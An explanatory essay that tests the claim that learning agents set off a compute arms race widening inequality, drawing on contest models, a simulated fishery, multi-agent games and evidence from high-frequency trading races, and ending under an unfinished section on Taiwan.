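# Do learning agents set off an arms race that widens inequality? The argument, the models and the evidence

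## The claim, its four links and how each can be tested

Learning agents are computer programs that choose actions toward a goal and improve their choices from data or experience. Firms use them to set prices and trade shares, and newer ones can take over long stretches of office work. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) is about pricing fish in a simulated market. Its appendix on societal impact warns that learning agents "might bring forth an 'arms-race' for the best means of production" as those means shift from traditional resources to computing power and technological know-how. It adds that this can increase social inequality.

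The warning ends there, and Danassis and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. Their simulation could hardly have tested it, because every simulated fisher learned with a neural network of the same size. The word "this" in their second sentence is also ambiguous. It could refer to the race or to the shift in production that starts the race, and the two readings call for different evidence.

Means of production are the resources needed to produce something: boats and crews for a fishing company, land and machines for a farm. The learning agents in the fishery are small. Each one receives the previous prices and its own previous effort and revenue, picks how hard to fish next, and adjusts by trial and error without any knowledge of economics. Agents built on large language models can plan and carry out tasks of many steps, but they cost far more to run. Danassis and colleagues ran all their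 simulations on a 12-core server processor, whereas the leading AI companies fill data centres.

Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train or run AI. Gan (2026) uses the word the same way in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Know-how is the skill of people or organisations in building, directing and checking learning agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, list compute costs and lack of expertise among the barriers to using AI agents well, but they also think widely available agents could narrow existing gaps.

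### Four links

The warning consists of four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: production comes to depend on compute and know-how, rivals overspend to get ahead of each other, those with more compute and know-how win more, and the gap between people widens.

Evidence for the shift in production would be that firms with more compute or better know-how produce or earn more than firms with similar land, machines and staff, and that this difference grows as learning agents spread. The evidence would count against it if learning agents made little difference to output, or if compute became so cheap that everyone had as much as they could use. In the second case, production would still require compute, but having it would no longer give any firm an advantage. Large purchases of AI are weak evidence either way, because firms sometimes buy things that don't raise output.

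An arms race here means that rivals, trying to get ahead of each other, spend more in total than they would if they decided together. Testing for a race therefore requires comparing their spending with that joint choice, not just measuring its size. Nobody observes the joint choice directly, but there is indirect evidence. If rivals keep matching each other's purchases while their market shares and combined earnings stay the same, that looks like a race. If each firm would have bought the same compute without any rivals, because the compute pays for itself, the spending is ordinary investment.

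Gan explicitly compares racing with coordination in a model of three AI companies working toward systems that surpass human scientists. The companies complete the last stretch in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the method is the right way to test whether there is a race.

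In Gan's model, only part of the gap between the two speeds comes from the contest itself, in which a company that speeds up lowers the others' odds of winning. Economists call this business stealing. Another part comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's decision that falls on others and is not reflected in prices. Here the externality is the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all three companies, because each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds. Overfishing works the same way, since the boat that takes an extra tonne keeps the revenue while every boat bears the loss of future stock. Rivals can therefore do too much of something even when there is little contest between them. The share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and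 the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent.

Comparing firms by how much compute they have is a poor way to test whether the better equipped win more. Firms with the most compute tend to be rich and well run already, so their success is weak evidence that compute helps. A better test uses cases where one party gets a better tool or more compute for reasons unrelated to its other strengths. The link holds if that party then pulls ahead, and fails if both do equally well or if the same tool helps the weaker party more.

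Wider inequality is a claim about people, so evidence about firms can mislead. If the same pension funds own two companies, one can drive the other out of business without changing any shareholder's income. Testing the claim requires evidence on the wages, profits and wealth that people receive or own. One common measure is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. A falling labour share usually widens the gap between people, because far fewer people live off capital than off wages, but wages can also become more unequal while the labour share stays the same. A rise in inequality that began before learning agents spread cannot be attributed to them without some further reason.

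Each link can hold where another fails. Two equally equipped firms can ruin each other's profits and still end up equal. In the simulated fishery, the fishers' earnings were nearly equal even where overfishing had depleted the stock. Inequality can also widen without a race. A company that owns the only good learning agent can grow rich with no rival, and a factory owner who replaces staff with software may widen the gap between owner and staff even if competitors do nothing. An advantage for the better equipped does not necessarily widen inequality either, since the party that gains better equipment may have started out poorer.

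### A contest between two firms

Economists have a standard model of rivals who spend to win a prize, called a contest. *The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Corchón, sets out the general version, which covers election advertising, lawsuits and lobbying. The simplest case fits the warning about learning agents well enough. Two firms, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profit from a new market. Each buys compute, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute bought. The loser doesn't get its money back.

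Let A buy *a* units and B buy *b* units, at a price of 1 per unit. A's expected profit is

100 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

A keeps buying as long as a further unit adds more to its expected winnings than the unit costs. Differentiating the first term gives what a small extra unit adds: 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)². A stops where this equals the price:

100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1.

B faces the same condition with the letters exchanged, so both firms buy the same amount. Setting *b* = *a* turns the left side into 100*a*/(4*a*²), or 25/*a*, which equals 1 when *a* is 25. Each firm therefore spends 25 on compute, and together they spend half the prize. Each wins half the time, so it collects 50 on average and keeps 25.

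Both firms would prefer to spend less. If neither spent anything, a coin toss would give each of them 50 on average, and if they agreed to buy only 10 units each, each would expect a profit of 40. But if B kept to that agreement, A's best reply would be to buy about 22 units, which would raise A's expected profit to roughly 47 and cut B's to roughly 22. B can foresee this. At 25 units each, neither firm can gain by changing its spending, but together they spend half the prize. The last unit that A buys raises A's expected winnings by 1 and lowers B's by 1, so the pair pays for it without increasing their combined winnings.

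More rivals waste a larger share of the prize. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a general formula in which *N* equal rivals together spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize, or two thirds with three firms and nine tenths with ten. The formula applies when every unit costs the same. If costs rise with the square of the amount bought, the wasted fraction halves, because steeply rising costs discourage the last purchases.

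Cheaper chips do not help the two firms either. If the price per unit falls by half for both, each buys 50 units instead of 25 but still spends 25 and keeps 25. In this model, a firm's profit depends on how its costs compare with the other firm's.

So let B pay 2 per unit while A still pays 1. B might rent from a cloud company at a mark-up, or buy in small lots. The stopping conditions become

100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1 for A,

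100*a*/(*a* + *b*)² = 2 for B.

Dividing the lower line by the upper gives *a*/*b* = 2, so A buys twice as much compute as B. Putting *a* = 2*b* into A's condition gives 100*b*/9*b*² = 1, which makes *b* 11.1 and *a* 22.2. Each unit costs B twice as much, so both firms spend 22.2. A wins two thirds of the time and B one third. A's expected profit is 66.7 − 22.2 = 44.4 and B's is 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1 (figures are rounded).

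A cost gap of 2 to 1 has become a profit gap of 4 to 1. Both firms spend the same amount, but this takes a third of A's expected winnings and two thirds of B's. Whenever there are two firms, expected profit equals the prize times the square of the chance of winning, so the profit ratio is the square of the cost ratio.

Know-how enters the model in the same way. If A's engineers get twice as much out of every chip, A is like a firm that pays half price. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) lists both among the ways economists model a stronger contestant: a lower cost of effort, or a multiplier on the effort itself. A chip shortage and a shortage of skilled people can therefore produce the same gap in profits. The same calculation covers both, but it is hard to tell from the profits which shortage caused the gap.

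The pattern becomes clearer with larger cost gaps.

| B's cost relative to A's | A's chance of winning | Spending by both firms together | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 times | 67% | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 times | 75% | 37.5 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 91% | 16.5 | 82.6 | 0.8 |

Total spending falls as the firms become less equal. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues report this as the usual result for rivals who value a prize differently, which affects the odds in the same way as a cost gap. B spends less because it has little chance of winning, so A can spend less too. Spending is highest when the firms are equal and neither gains an edge, and it is very low when the gap between them is widest. This is at odds with the warning, which suggests that the race and inequality grow together. In the model, equal firms race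 hard because of the prize, and the inequality comes from the difference in costs.

Still, it is the contest that turns a modest difference in costs into a large difference in profits, and the effect can be much harsher with more than two firms. If a second firm that pays 1 per unit joins, B, which pays 2 per unit, faces two better-equipped rivals. By Corchón's condition for which firms take part, B then spends nothing and makes no profit, compared with a profit of 11.1 against one rival.

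Unequal costs also change who wants the race to stop. Equal firms would both welcome a ban on spending, since a coin toss would then give each 50 on average instead of 25. At a cost gap of 2 to 1, A, the stronger firm, would still gain a little from a ban. By Corchón's formulas, once the ratio exceeds one plus the square root of two, about 2.4, the stronger firm earns more by racing than it would under a ban, so it has no reason to agree to one.

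These are all averages. If a single winner takes the whole prize, even two equal firms finish a contest far apart, one with a profit of 75 and the other with a loss of 25. Corchón notes that the chance of winning can also stand for a share of the prize, as when two firms divide a market, and then the profits above are what the firms actually get. Which reading fits depends on the market, and it matters for inequality because luck evens out over a long series of small winner-take-all contests but not in a single enormous one.

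### When the prize can grow

The model's main limit is that the prize stays at 100 however much the firms spend, so every unit of compute beyond the bare minimum reduces their combined profit. This assumption is reasonable for two trading firms pursuing the same price difference, but poor for a company that uses compute to design a new drug.

Corchón's general version lets the prize grow with effort. Suppose every unit of compute costs 1 and adds 0.5 to the prize. The buyer recovers that 0.5 through its share of the larger prize, so each unit in effect costs it only 0.5, and each firm now buys 50 units instead of 25. Together they spend 100, which raises the prize to 150. Each firm collects 75 on average and is left with 25 after paying for its compute, the same as before. Spending has doubled, but the pair still loses 50 compared with buying nothing. If a unit added more than 1 to the prize,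 the firms would want to buy it even if they decided together, and their spending would no longer count as a race. The quantity to look for in real markets is therefore how much additional compute adds to the total prize, which company accounts seldom show.

Customers are also missing, and a race that is bad for the racers may be very good for the people who buy from them, as a price war is. Gan's model of AI companies leaves out customers' gains, which Gan lists among its limits. Corchón concludes that someone concerned with the welfare of society as a whole would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a contest in research and development. Much of the money that the two firms lose becomes income for whoever sells chips and electricity, which could matter more for inequality between people than anything that happens between A and B.

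### Measuring the gap

Two measures are enough for most comparisons of inequality. The Gini coefficient is the one economists use for national incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals the sum of the absolute differences in income between every pair of people, counting each pair in both directions, divided by twice the number of people times their total income.

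If four people have incomes of 25, 5, 5 and 5, three pairs differ by 20 and the other three pairs do not differ. The differences sum to 120 when each pair is counted twice. Total income is 40, so the divisor is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and the Gini coefficient is 120/320 = 0.375.

The Jain index rises as incomes become more even and reaches 1 when they are equal. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) proposed it in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* to judge how evenly a computer network serves its users. It is the square of the total income divided by the product of the number of people and the sum of their squared incomes. For the same four people, the square of the total is 1,600. The squared incomes are 625, 25, 25 and 25, which sum to 700, and four times that is 2,800. The index is 1,600/2,800 = 0.571.

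Jain, Chiu and Hawe chose this formula partly because its values are easy to interpret. If 10 people out of 100 split 20 dollars equally and the others get nothing, the index is 0.10. So a value of 0.571 describes a group as uneven as one in which 57 percent share everything equally and the rest have nothing. The index is lowest, at 1/*N*, when one of *N* people has everything.

The possible range of both measures depends on group size. With four people, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 and the Jain index cannot fall below 0.25, so figures for a handful of firms are not directly comparable with figures for a country. In the contest with unequal costs, the expected profits of 44.4 and 11.1 give a Gini coefficient of 0.30 and a Jain index of 0.735.

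The Gini coefficient and the Jain index don't depend on how much there is to share, so doubling or halving everyone's income changes neither. If an arms race cuts the expected profits of two equal firms from 50 each to 25 each, the Gini coefficient stays at 0 and the Jain index stays at 1, so a perfectly even split is not evidence that there was no race.

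## A simulated fishery run by learning agents

In the fishery that Danassis and colleagues built, eight learning agents compete to harvest four resources, like four kinds of fish. In each round, the agents decide how hard to fish, their catch goes to market, and the fish left in the water breed. Because the agents already compete for something that can run out, this fishery is the natural place to start looking for the arms race.

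### Stock, catch and prices

The stock regrows along the Ricker curve, a standard one in fisheries biology. If *x* is the amount left after fishing and *S* is the level at which an unfished stock settles, the next round starts with

*x* × e^(*r*(1 − *x*/*S*)),

where *r* is the growth rate. Take *r* = 1. Harvesters who leave half of *S* in the water find 82 percent of *S* there in the next round, so they can take 32 percent of *S* every round for ever. If they leave only a tenth, the stock recovers to 25 percent, and fishing it back down to a tenth yields less than half as much.

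More effort brings in more fish, though each unit of effort catches less when the stock is thin. The harvesters share the catch according to their effort. A harvester that holds back therefore gets, on average, only an eighth of the offspring of the fish it leaves in the water.

Eight classes of buyer, with different tastes in fish, buy the catch. In the baseline version, prices settle at the market equilibrium, where buyers want as much of each fish as the harvesters have landed. These prices do little to protect the stock. Suppose the buyers had 80 to spend on one kind of fish. A catch of 40 tonnes would sell at 2 per tonne. If overfishing cut the catch to 20 tonnes, the price would double to 4 per tonne, and the harvesters would together still earn 80.

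As an alternative to market pricing, Danassis and colleagues add a ninth learner, the policymaker, which sets the prices and catches no fish. Its reward combines several goals, including sustainability, fairness, low waste and the welfare of buyers and sellers, and whoever runs the simulation sets the weight of each. If sustainability has enough weight, the policymaker can, for instance, learn to lower the price of a fish that is running low.

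Each harvester trains its own small neural network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Danassis and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times. When fish were scarce, market prices led to depletion in 9.79 percent of episodes, where an episode is one run of the fishery over many rounds. The rate fell to 4.59 percent with the standard policymaker and to 2.24 percent with one whose only objective was sustainability. This is decent evidence that a learned price can reduce overfishing, but the experiment did not examine compute.

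### How equal is 0.98?

The harvesters' earnings stayed close together throughout, with a Jain index of at least 0.98, where 1 means perfect equality. The index equals 1/(1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of earnings divided by their mean, so small differences in earnings barely lower it. At 0.98, *v* is 1/7, which means the standard deviation is about 14 percent of the mean.

A Jain index of 0.98 can reflect small but not negligible gaps among eight harvesters. If average earnings are 100, four harvesters could earn 114 and the other four 86, so that the richer half earns a third more than the poorer half (a Gini coefficient of 0.07). Or one harvester could earn 138 and the other seven 95 each, which puts it 46 percent ahead of each of the others (a Gini coefficient of 0.05).

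Small gaps are no surprise, though, because the harvesters have the same network and training, and their skill at fishing never changes. They also can't spend their revenue on compute, so they have nothing to overspend on. They do race each other to the fish, but this is ordinary overfishing and would also happen among eight people fishing from rowing boats.

Equally equipped learners can still end up with unequal catches. *Kant-Q* (2026) reports on five learners in another simulated lake, each rewarded for the group's total catch. They kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average. But the Gini coefficient of their catches was 0.30, because a reward that depends only on the total gives learners no reason to prefer an even split. An algorithm that made all five take the same action got 120 tons for each of them. So a gap that opens up in a simulation where agents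 can buy compute doesn't by itself show that compute caused it.

The date of the warning matters a little for what it could refer to. The paper first appeared online in June 2021 and was revised in April 2022 and January 2023, so the warning was written no later than about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and perhaps as early as 2021. The only learning agents in the paper are small reinforcement learners like the harvesters, so it makes sense to ask first what happens when learners of that kind are unequally equipped.

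### Learners of unequal strength

The best measurement of how much additional compute helps a small learner comes from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 learners with networks of different depths and widths and training runs of different lengths. Snapshots of these learners then played each other, with 1,024 games per pair. A learner with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time.

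The simple contest between two firms predicts exactly this result. In Jones's toy explanation, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. The match is less exact for larger gaps, where Hex, if anything, rewards a lead in compute slightly more than the contest model predicts. Jones puts ten times the compute at 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess, or about 95 percent of games won, whereas the model gives 91 percent.

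The advantage of having more compute also disappears once both learners play perfectly. On the largest board in the experiment, 9 by 9, a learner needed a little under three hours on one graphics card to reach perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for this by about seven, so whether a lead matters depends on how hard the game is relative to the compute available to everyone. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds similarly regular relationships between compute and network size in Connect Four and Pentago, so the regularity isn't unique to Hex.

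But in these games, one player's win is the other's loss. There is no stock to deplete, and the players don't pay for their compute.

Games about a limited resource give messier results. In the minority game, a toy model that physicists use for markets and traffic, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two rooms, and those in the emptier room win. In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues gave some of 101 agents a memory of the last three results and the others a memory of the last six. An agent's strategy is a table with one row for every possible recent history, so a strategy for the longer memory has 64 rows instead of 8.

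The agents with the longer memory beat the 50 percent win rate of a coin toss as long as they made up no more than about 55 percent of the population. They profited from patterns that the short-memory agents left behind. When nearly everyone had the longer memory, they crowded into the same rooms, and a lone short-memory agent won as much as the average long-memory one. The long-memory agents' advantage didn't come at the others' expense. When the game had more than 60 short-memory agents, those agents won as much as they would have playing only among themselves. The gap between the groups came from points that nobody would otherwise have won.

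In *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, Li, Riolo and Savit came closer to an arms race by letting agents' memory lengths change. After every 20,000 rounds, they gave half of the poorest agents new strategies, possibly with a different memory length. In most of the runs they describe, the poorest agents were the bottom 10 percent. At the start, agents with a memory of about six did best. Hundreds of generations later, the richest agents had short memories in all of the roughly 140 experiments. With 401 agents, average wealth dropped sharply at a memory of about seven.

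This result is weak evidence against the warning, even though agents could acquire more capacity and those with the most ended up poorest. The strategies were random tables, so a longer memory gave an agent more rows of random answers and no training to improve them. The agents also did not pay for memory or choose how much of it to get.

Neural networks learn to use additional capacity, but how they use it depends on the game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) varied network size in two small video games. In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. In Wolfpack, they hunt prey and earn more if they are together at the kill. Larger networks made the learners more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The paper's explanation for Gathering is that aggression is harder to learn there than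 peaceful picking. These results suggest that harvesters with larger networks could be either worse or better for the fish, but they don't show whether a player with a larger network out-earns one with a smaller network.

### The same question with language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, returned to a similar game with seven small language models. In each round, an agent either tries to use a shared resource, such as a charging point, or holds back. If too many try, the resource is overloaded. When capacity was scarce, the more sophisticated populations, with mixed models that adapted to experience, caused more overload than the simplest one. When there was room for more than about half of the agents, the sophisticated populations caused less. The comparison favors the simplest population because its agents had the right rate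 of access built in, while the others had to find it.

When the resource in that experiment had room for only one agent, a favoured group won 84 percent of the time, while the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds. The rules also count staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. Since at most 8.5 percent of rounds were free of overload, the favoured agents must have scored nearly all of their wins by staying away, so their high win rate isn't evidence that a few agents get rich from the resource as the system fails. Nor were they better equipped. They differed from the other agents because Johnson had assigned them a tendency to go along with their model's forecast, and the largest of the seven models started out at the opposite end of that scale.

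Fishery experiments with larger language models have mostly avoided differences in ability between agents. Many use GovSim, the simulated lake that the study with the uneven catches also borrowed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to fish, and changes this by giving one agent the power to seize whatever is left in the pool. This makes the agents unequal in power but not in compute. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs every agent in a group on the same model, because differences in capability might by themselves produce leadership, deference or exploitation. That is sensible for a study of relationships between agents, but the warning is about those differences, so the study can't test it.

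Two simulations outside fishing let agents spend resources to improve their performance. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), six identical agents start with 38 units of energy, lose 3 a day, and use 0.08 for every call to their language model. They earn energy by solving tasks, so an idle agent runs out by day 13 of the 25-day run. As in a compute race, agents must spend resources to think, but here they can only get more calls, not a better model.

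In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents in a simulated labour market choose between bidding for work and training to get better at it. Open price bidding lowered wages and reduced training, while pay for performance increased training. So fiercer competition can reduce investment in skill, presumably because agents that earn little per job can't afford time off to train. The simulation leaves out the cost of compute.

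### An experiment that would test the warning

None of these experiments lets learners that share a resource spend their earnings on becoming better learners, though that feedback loop is the main worry. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that wealth buys more capable agents, which then extract more wealth, but does not simulate this. The fishery of Danassis and colleagues could be adapted to test it, and since the original ran on a single server processor, the computing needs should be manageable. The following is a design, with no results.

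The experiment should first test whether more compute raises a harvester's earnings. It may not, because a harvester sees only a few numbers, and a larger network may find nothing more in them. The test would give one randomly chosen harvester a larger network or longer training, leave the other seven unchanged, and compare earnings. If there is no difference, the fishery is too simple for the purpose and needs something worth predicting, such as seasons or fish that move around. The result could go either way. Harvesters compete for a larger share of the catch, as in the contest, but because there are four kinds of fish, they can also gain by going after one that the others neglect, as in the minority game.

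In the main experiment, every harvester can spend part of its revenue on compute at the end of each season. The compute should be rented, so that a harvester has to pay again each season to keep its lead, and the harvester's reward should be its revenue minus what it spent. The experiment should record spending on compute, the fish stock, and the Gini coefficient of earnings after compute costs. A control group of fisheries would run for just as long without any purchases, since identical learners can end up with unequal earnings even when none of them buys compute.

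The spending on compute amounts to a race if the eight harvesters, when free to choose, buy more than the amount that would maximize their combined profit if all had to buy the same. This common requirement should apply only to compute and leave each harvester free to fish as it likes. Otherwise the comparison would mix up the waste from the race with the damage from overfishing.

The contest model gives a rough prediction. If total revenue were fixed and each harvester's share equalled its share of compute, eight equal harvesters would spend seven eighths of their revenue on compute, and the Gini coefficient of profits would stay at 0. If one of them could buy compute at half price, it would take 53 percent of the revenue, each of the others would get just under 7 percent, and the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.78. A real fishery would probably produce milder results, because effort and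 luck also matter and more compute may stop helping at some point.

One more version of the simulation tests the feedback loop. All harvesters pay the same price for compute, and one, again picked at random, receives a single windfall early on. If its lead grows over the following seasons, wealth is producing more wealth. If the lead fades, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, even if compute raises earnings.

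Eight repetitions would be too few for this. Episodes that use the same trained harvesters aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of separate training runs, and depletion is rare enough that a handful of runs could easily give a misleading result. It would also be worth bringing back the policymaker and letting it set the price of compute as well as the price of fish. A tax on compute might stop the harvesters from wasting money trying to outcompete each other, or it might keep those that are behind from catching up.

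## Trading firms: a race for speed, then for computing power

Stock traders, unlike the harvesters in the simulated fishery, can buy better equipment, and they have spent heavily on it for decades. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Because exchanges can time-stamp every message these computers send, economists know more about this race for speed than about any other race between automated agents.

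Most of the agents in the race for speed did not learn, though. The opportunities that fast traders chase are so obvious that the only difficulty is getting there first. To save time, firms moved their trading rules from software into specialised hardware. A typical rule might buy a fund as soon as the futures on the same shares jump by a certain amount. Engineers can revise such a rule overnight, but while the market is open, the machine just carries it out. The race is therefore good evidence on how automated rivals overspend, but only weak evidence on learning agents. Learning came later, with the chips that trading firms now buy to train forecasting models.

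### How an outdated price becomes a prize

Most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and handle new messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Market makers are traders who keep both kinds of offer on the list. They buy a little below what a share is worth and sell a little above it, and the gap between the two prices, called the spread, pays for their service.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race to this way of running an exchange. When news changes what a share is worth, every offer on the list is briefly out of date. The news is often a price change in another market, such as a jump in S&P 500 futures in Chicago, and all the fast firms see it at almost the same moment. Market makers rush to cancel their old offers while other firms try to accept them first, a practice traders call sniping. Because the exchange processes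 messages one at a time, one firm's message is handled first even if all the firms are equally fast. If five equally fast firms react and one owns the outdated offer, that firm gets sniped four times out of five.

Suppose a share is worth 1,000 pence, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at 999 pence each or sell 1,000 at 1,001. Then news lifts the value to 1,005 pence. The first firm to buy at 1,001 gains 4 pence a share, or £40. If news of this size, good or bad, arrives ten times a day, these races are worth £400 a day. If five firms compete, all faster than the market maker, each wins £80 a day on average.

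A telecoms company now offers a faster line for £60 a day. If only one firm rented it, that firm would win every race and keep £340 a day after paying for the line, while the other four would get nothing. So all five rent it, each again wins a fifth of the races, and each keeps £20 a day instead of £80. Together they spend £300 a day competing for the same £400 prize.

The prize stays the same because it depends only on how often news moves the price and how far. An offer that is outdated for a thousandth of a second is worth as much to the winner as one that is outdated for a tenth. If the five firms decided together, none would pay for the fast line and they would share the £400, so their spending is an arms race in the strict sense. It is also harsher than the simple contest over compute, because on an exchange the firm with the slightest lead wins almost every time, while in that contest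 a slightly better-equipped firm was only slightly more likely to win.

Budish, Cramton and Shim found this pattern in two nearly identical products, S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that holds the same 500 stocks. A typical price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from trading on one hardly changed. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

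The equipment is expensive. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut the time signals take to travel between Chicago and New York by a few thousandths of a second. Since then, firms have built microwave links, rented rooftops next to exchanges and paid for places inside the exchanges' data centres. They also compete for skilled staff, who may matter more than any of the hardware.

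### Who pays for the race

The market maker in the example loses £400 a day to snipers and has to get it back from someone. Suppose 80 ordinary investors a day each trade 1,000 shares with it, paying 1 penny per share more than the share is worth when they buy, or getting 1 penny less when they sell. That brings in £800. Half of this covers the losses to snipers. The other half goes to ten traders who know something the market maker doesn't, such as the result of a drug trial, and who also gain 4 pence a share.

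Without the races, competition between market makers would push their margin down from 1 penny to about 0.56 pence. Investors would then pay £444 a day, just enough to cover what the informed traders take, so the races were costing them an extra £356 a day. A faster market maker wouldn't have been any cheaper for them. It could cancel some of its outdated offers in time, but it could also earn money by sniping others, so it would only make markets if that paid as well as sniping.

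Bad weather provides direct evidence for this. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites earlier work by Shkilko and Sokolov on days when rain or snow disrupted some fast trading strategies in the United States. On those days, the spreads that investors paid fell by 2.6 percent. The weather has nothing to do with how well a firm is run, so the drop is hard to explain except by the loss of speed. The effect is modest, but the weather disrupted only some of the fast trading.

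### The races in London

For a long time nobody could count the races, because an exchange's ordinary records contain only the orders that changed something and so omit a sniper who arrives second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, overcame this problem with the help of Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest companies. The data cover 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to firms whose order or cancellation came too late.

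They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price within half a thousandth of a second, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. That window is too short for one trader to be reacting to the other. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random arrivals of messages would have produced fewer than four apparent races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

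Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. With a looser time limit of three thousandths of a second, the figure rises to 44 percent.

Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the losses. The top three had 55 percent of the wins and 66 percent of the losses. Among the fastest firms, then, winning a race looks a lot like chance, and their advantage is that they account for nearly all the entries.

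Slower firms, those outside the top six, had posted 58 percent of the offers that racers took. When racers went for one of their offers, these firms tried to cancel it only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the top six. The top six also trade against each other in races, and those trades make up nearly a third of all race volume. In Swedish data that Aquilina and colleagues mention, Baron and colleagues found that the faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more. This is consistent with better equipment raising profits, although the faster firms may also have been better at other things.

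A single race is worth only about £2 on average, and about one in five loses money within a second. Together, the races cost 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. The whole cost of trading immediately instead of waiting is only a few pounds on the same amount, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut it by 17 percent.

The total is about £60 million a year for Britain and about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how one defines a race. It is less reliable than the British figure because it is based on the assumption that other countries' exchanges work like London's did during nine weeks in 2015. It could easily be too low for speed races in general, since it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

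The $5 billion is also what firms stand to win from the race, which may differ from what they spend on it. If new firms could easily join, spending would rise until little profit was left. Because six firms are so far ahead, they probably keep some of the money as profit. Investors pay the same either way, but money spent on cables and rooftops is lost to society as a whole, while profit is only a transfer from investors to the firms.

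Among people, the race presumably widens the gap at the top, because it moves money from many investors to the owners and staff of a few firms. But the amounts are small, and Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households needn't worry about the races when deciding about saving and retirement. People who own no shares, directly or through a pension, pay almost nothing for the race, and they tend to be poorer than people who own some.

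### Didn't computers make trading cheaper?

The best argument in defence of the fast traders is that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative, according to the early studies surveyed in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). But high-frequency firms also worsened the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, though they didn't start it. Even so, few investors would want to return to floor trading.

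Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has been good for investors overall. But most of the savings came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over millionths of a second. Computers saved a lot of work when they replaced human market makers, but making one slightly faster than a rival's saves none. The estimate of 17 percent covers only the effect of ending the race, with computers still doing the trading.

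### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish, Cramton and Shim would let trading firms keep their computers but change how the exchange handles messages. The exchange would collect them for a short time, say a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction, instead of handling them one by one. Everyone who trades in that auction would pay or receive the same price, the one at which supply meets demand.

In the earlier example, this gives the market maker time to cancel its offer to sell at 1,001 pence. If it doesn't, five firms have to outbid each other for the shares, because being first no longer helps. The price climbs towards 1,005 pence, and most of the profit goes to the market maker instead of the fastest sniper. A faster line still helps if the news breaks just before the auction. But a firm that is 100 millionths of a second ahead of its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last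 thousandth of the interval, which hardly justifies the line's cost of £60 a day.

The drawback is delay, since no one can trade between auctions and the price can't move. Aldridge discusses a model by Du and Zhu in which, if news comes at unpredictable times, it is best to trade far more often than news arrives. Auctions every tenth of a second could well be frequent enough. If races are a rough guide to how often news arrives, there would be about 600 auctions for each piece of news.

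In a simulation of 20,000 traders in Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), an ordinary exchange produced 52 percent more total benefit than a batch auction, partly because an auction makes even the most impatient traders wait for half an interval on average. How much this matters depends on the length of the interval. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, the average wait would be a twentieth of a second, which would probably bother only traders who compete on speed. Aldridge, too, treats the simulation as refining the case for auctions rather than refuting it.

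#### What happened in Taiwan

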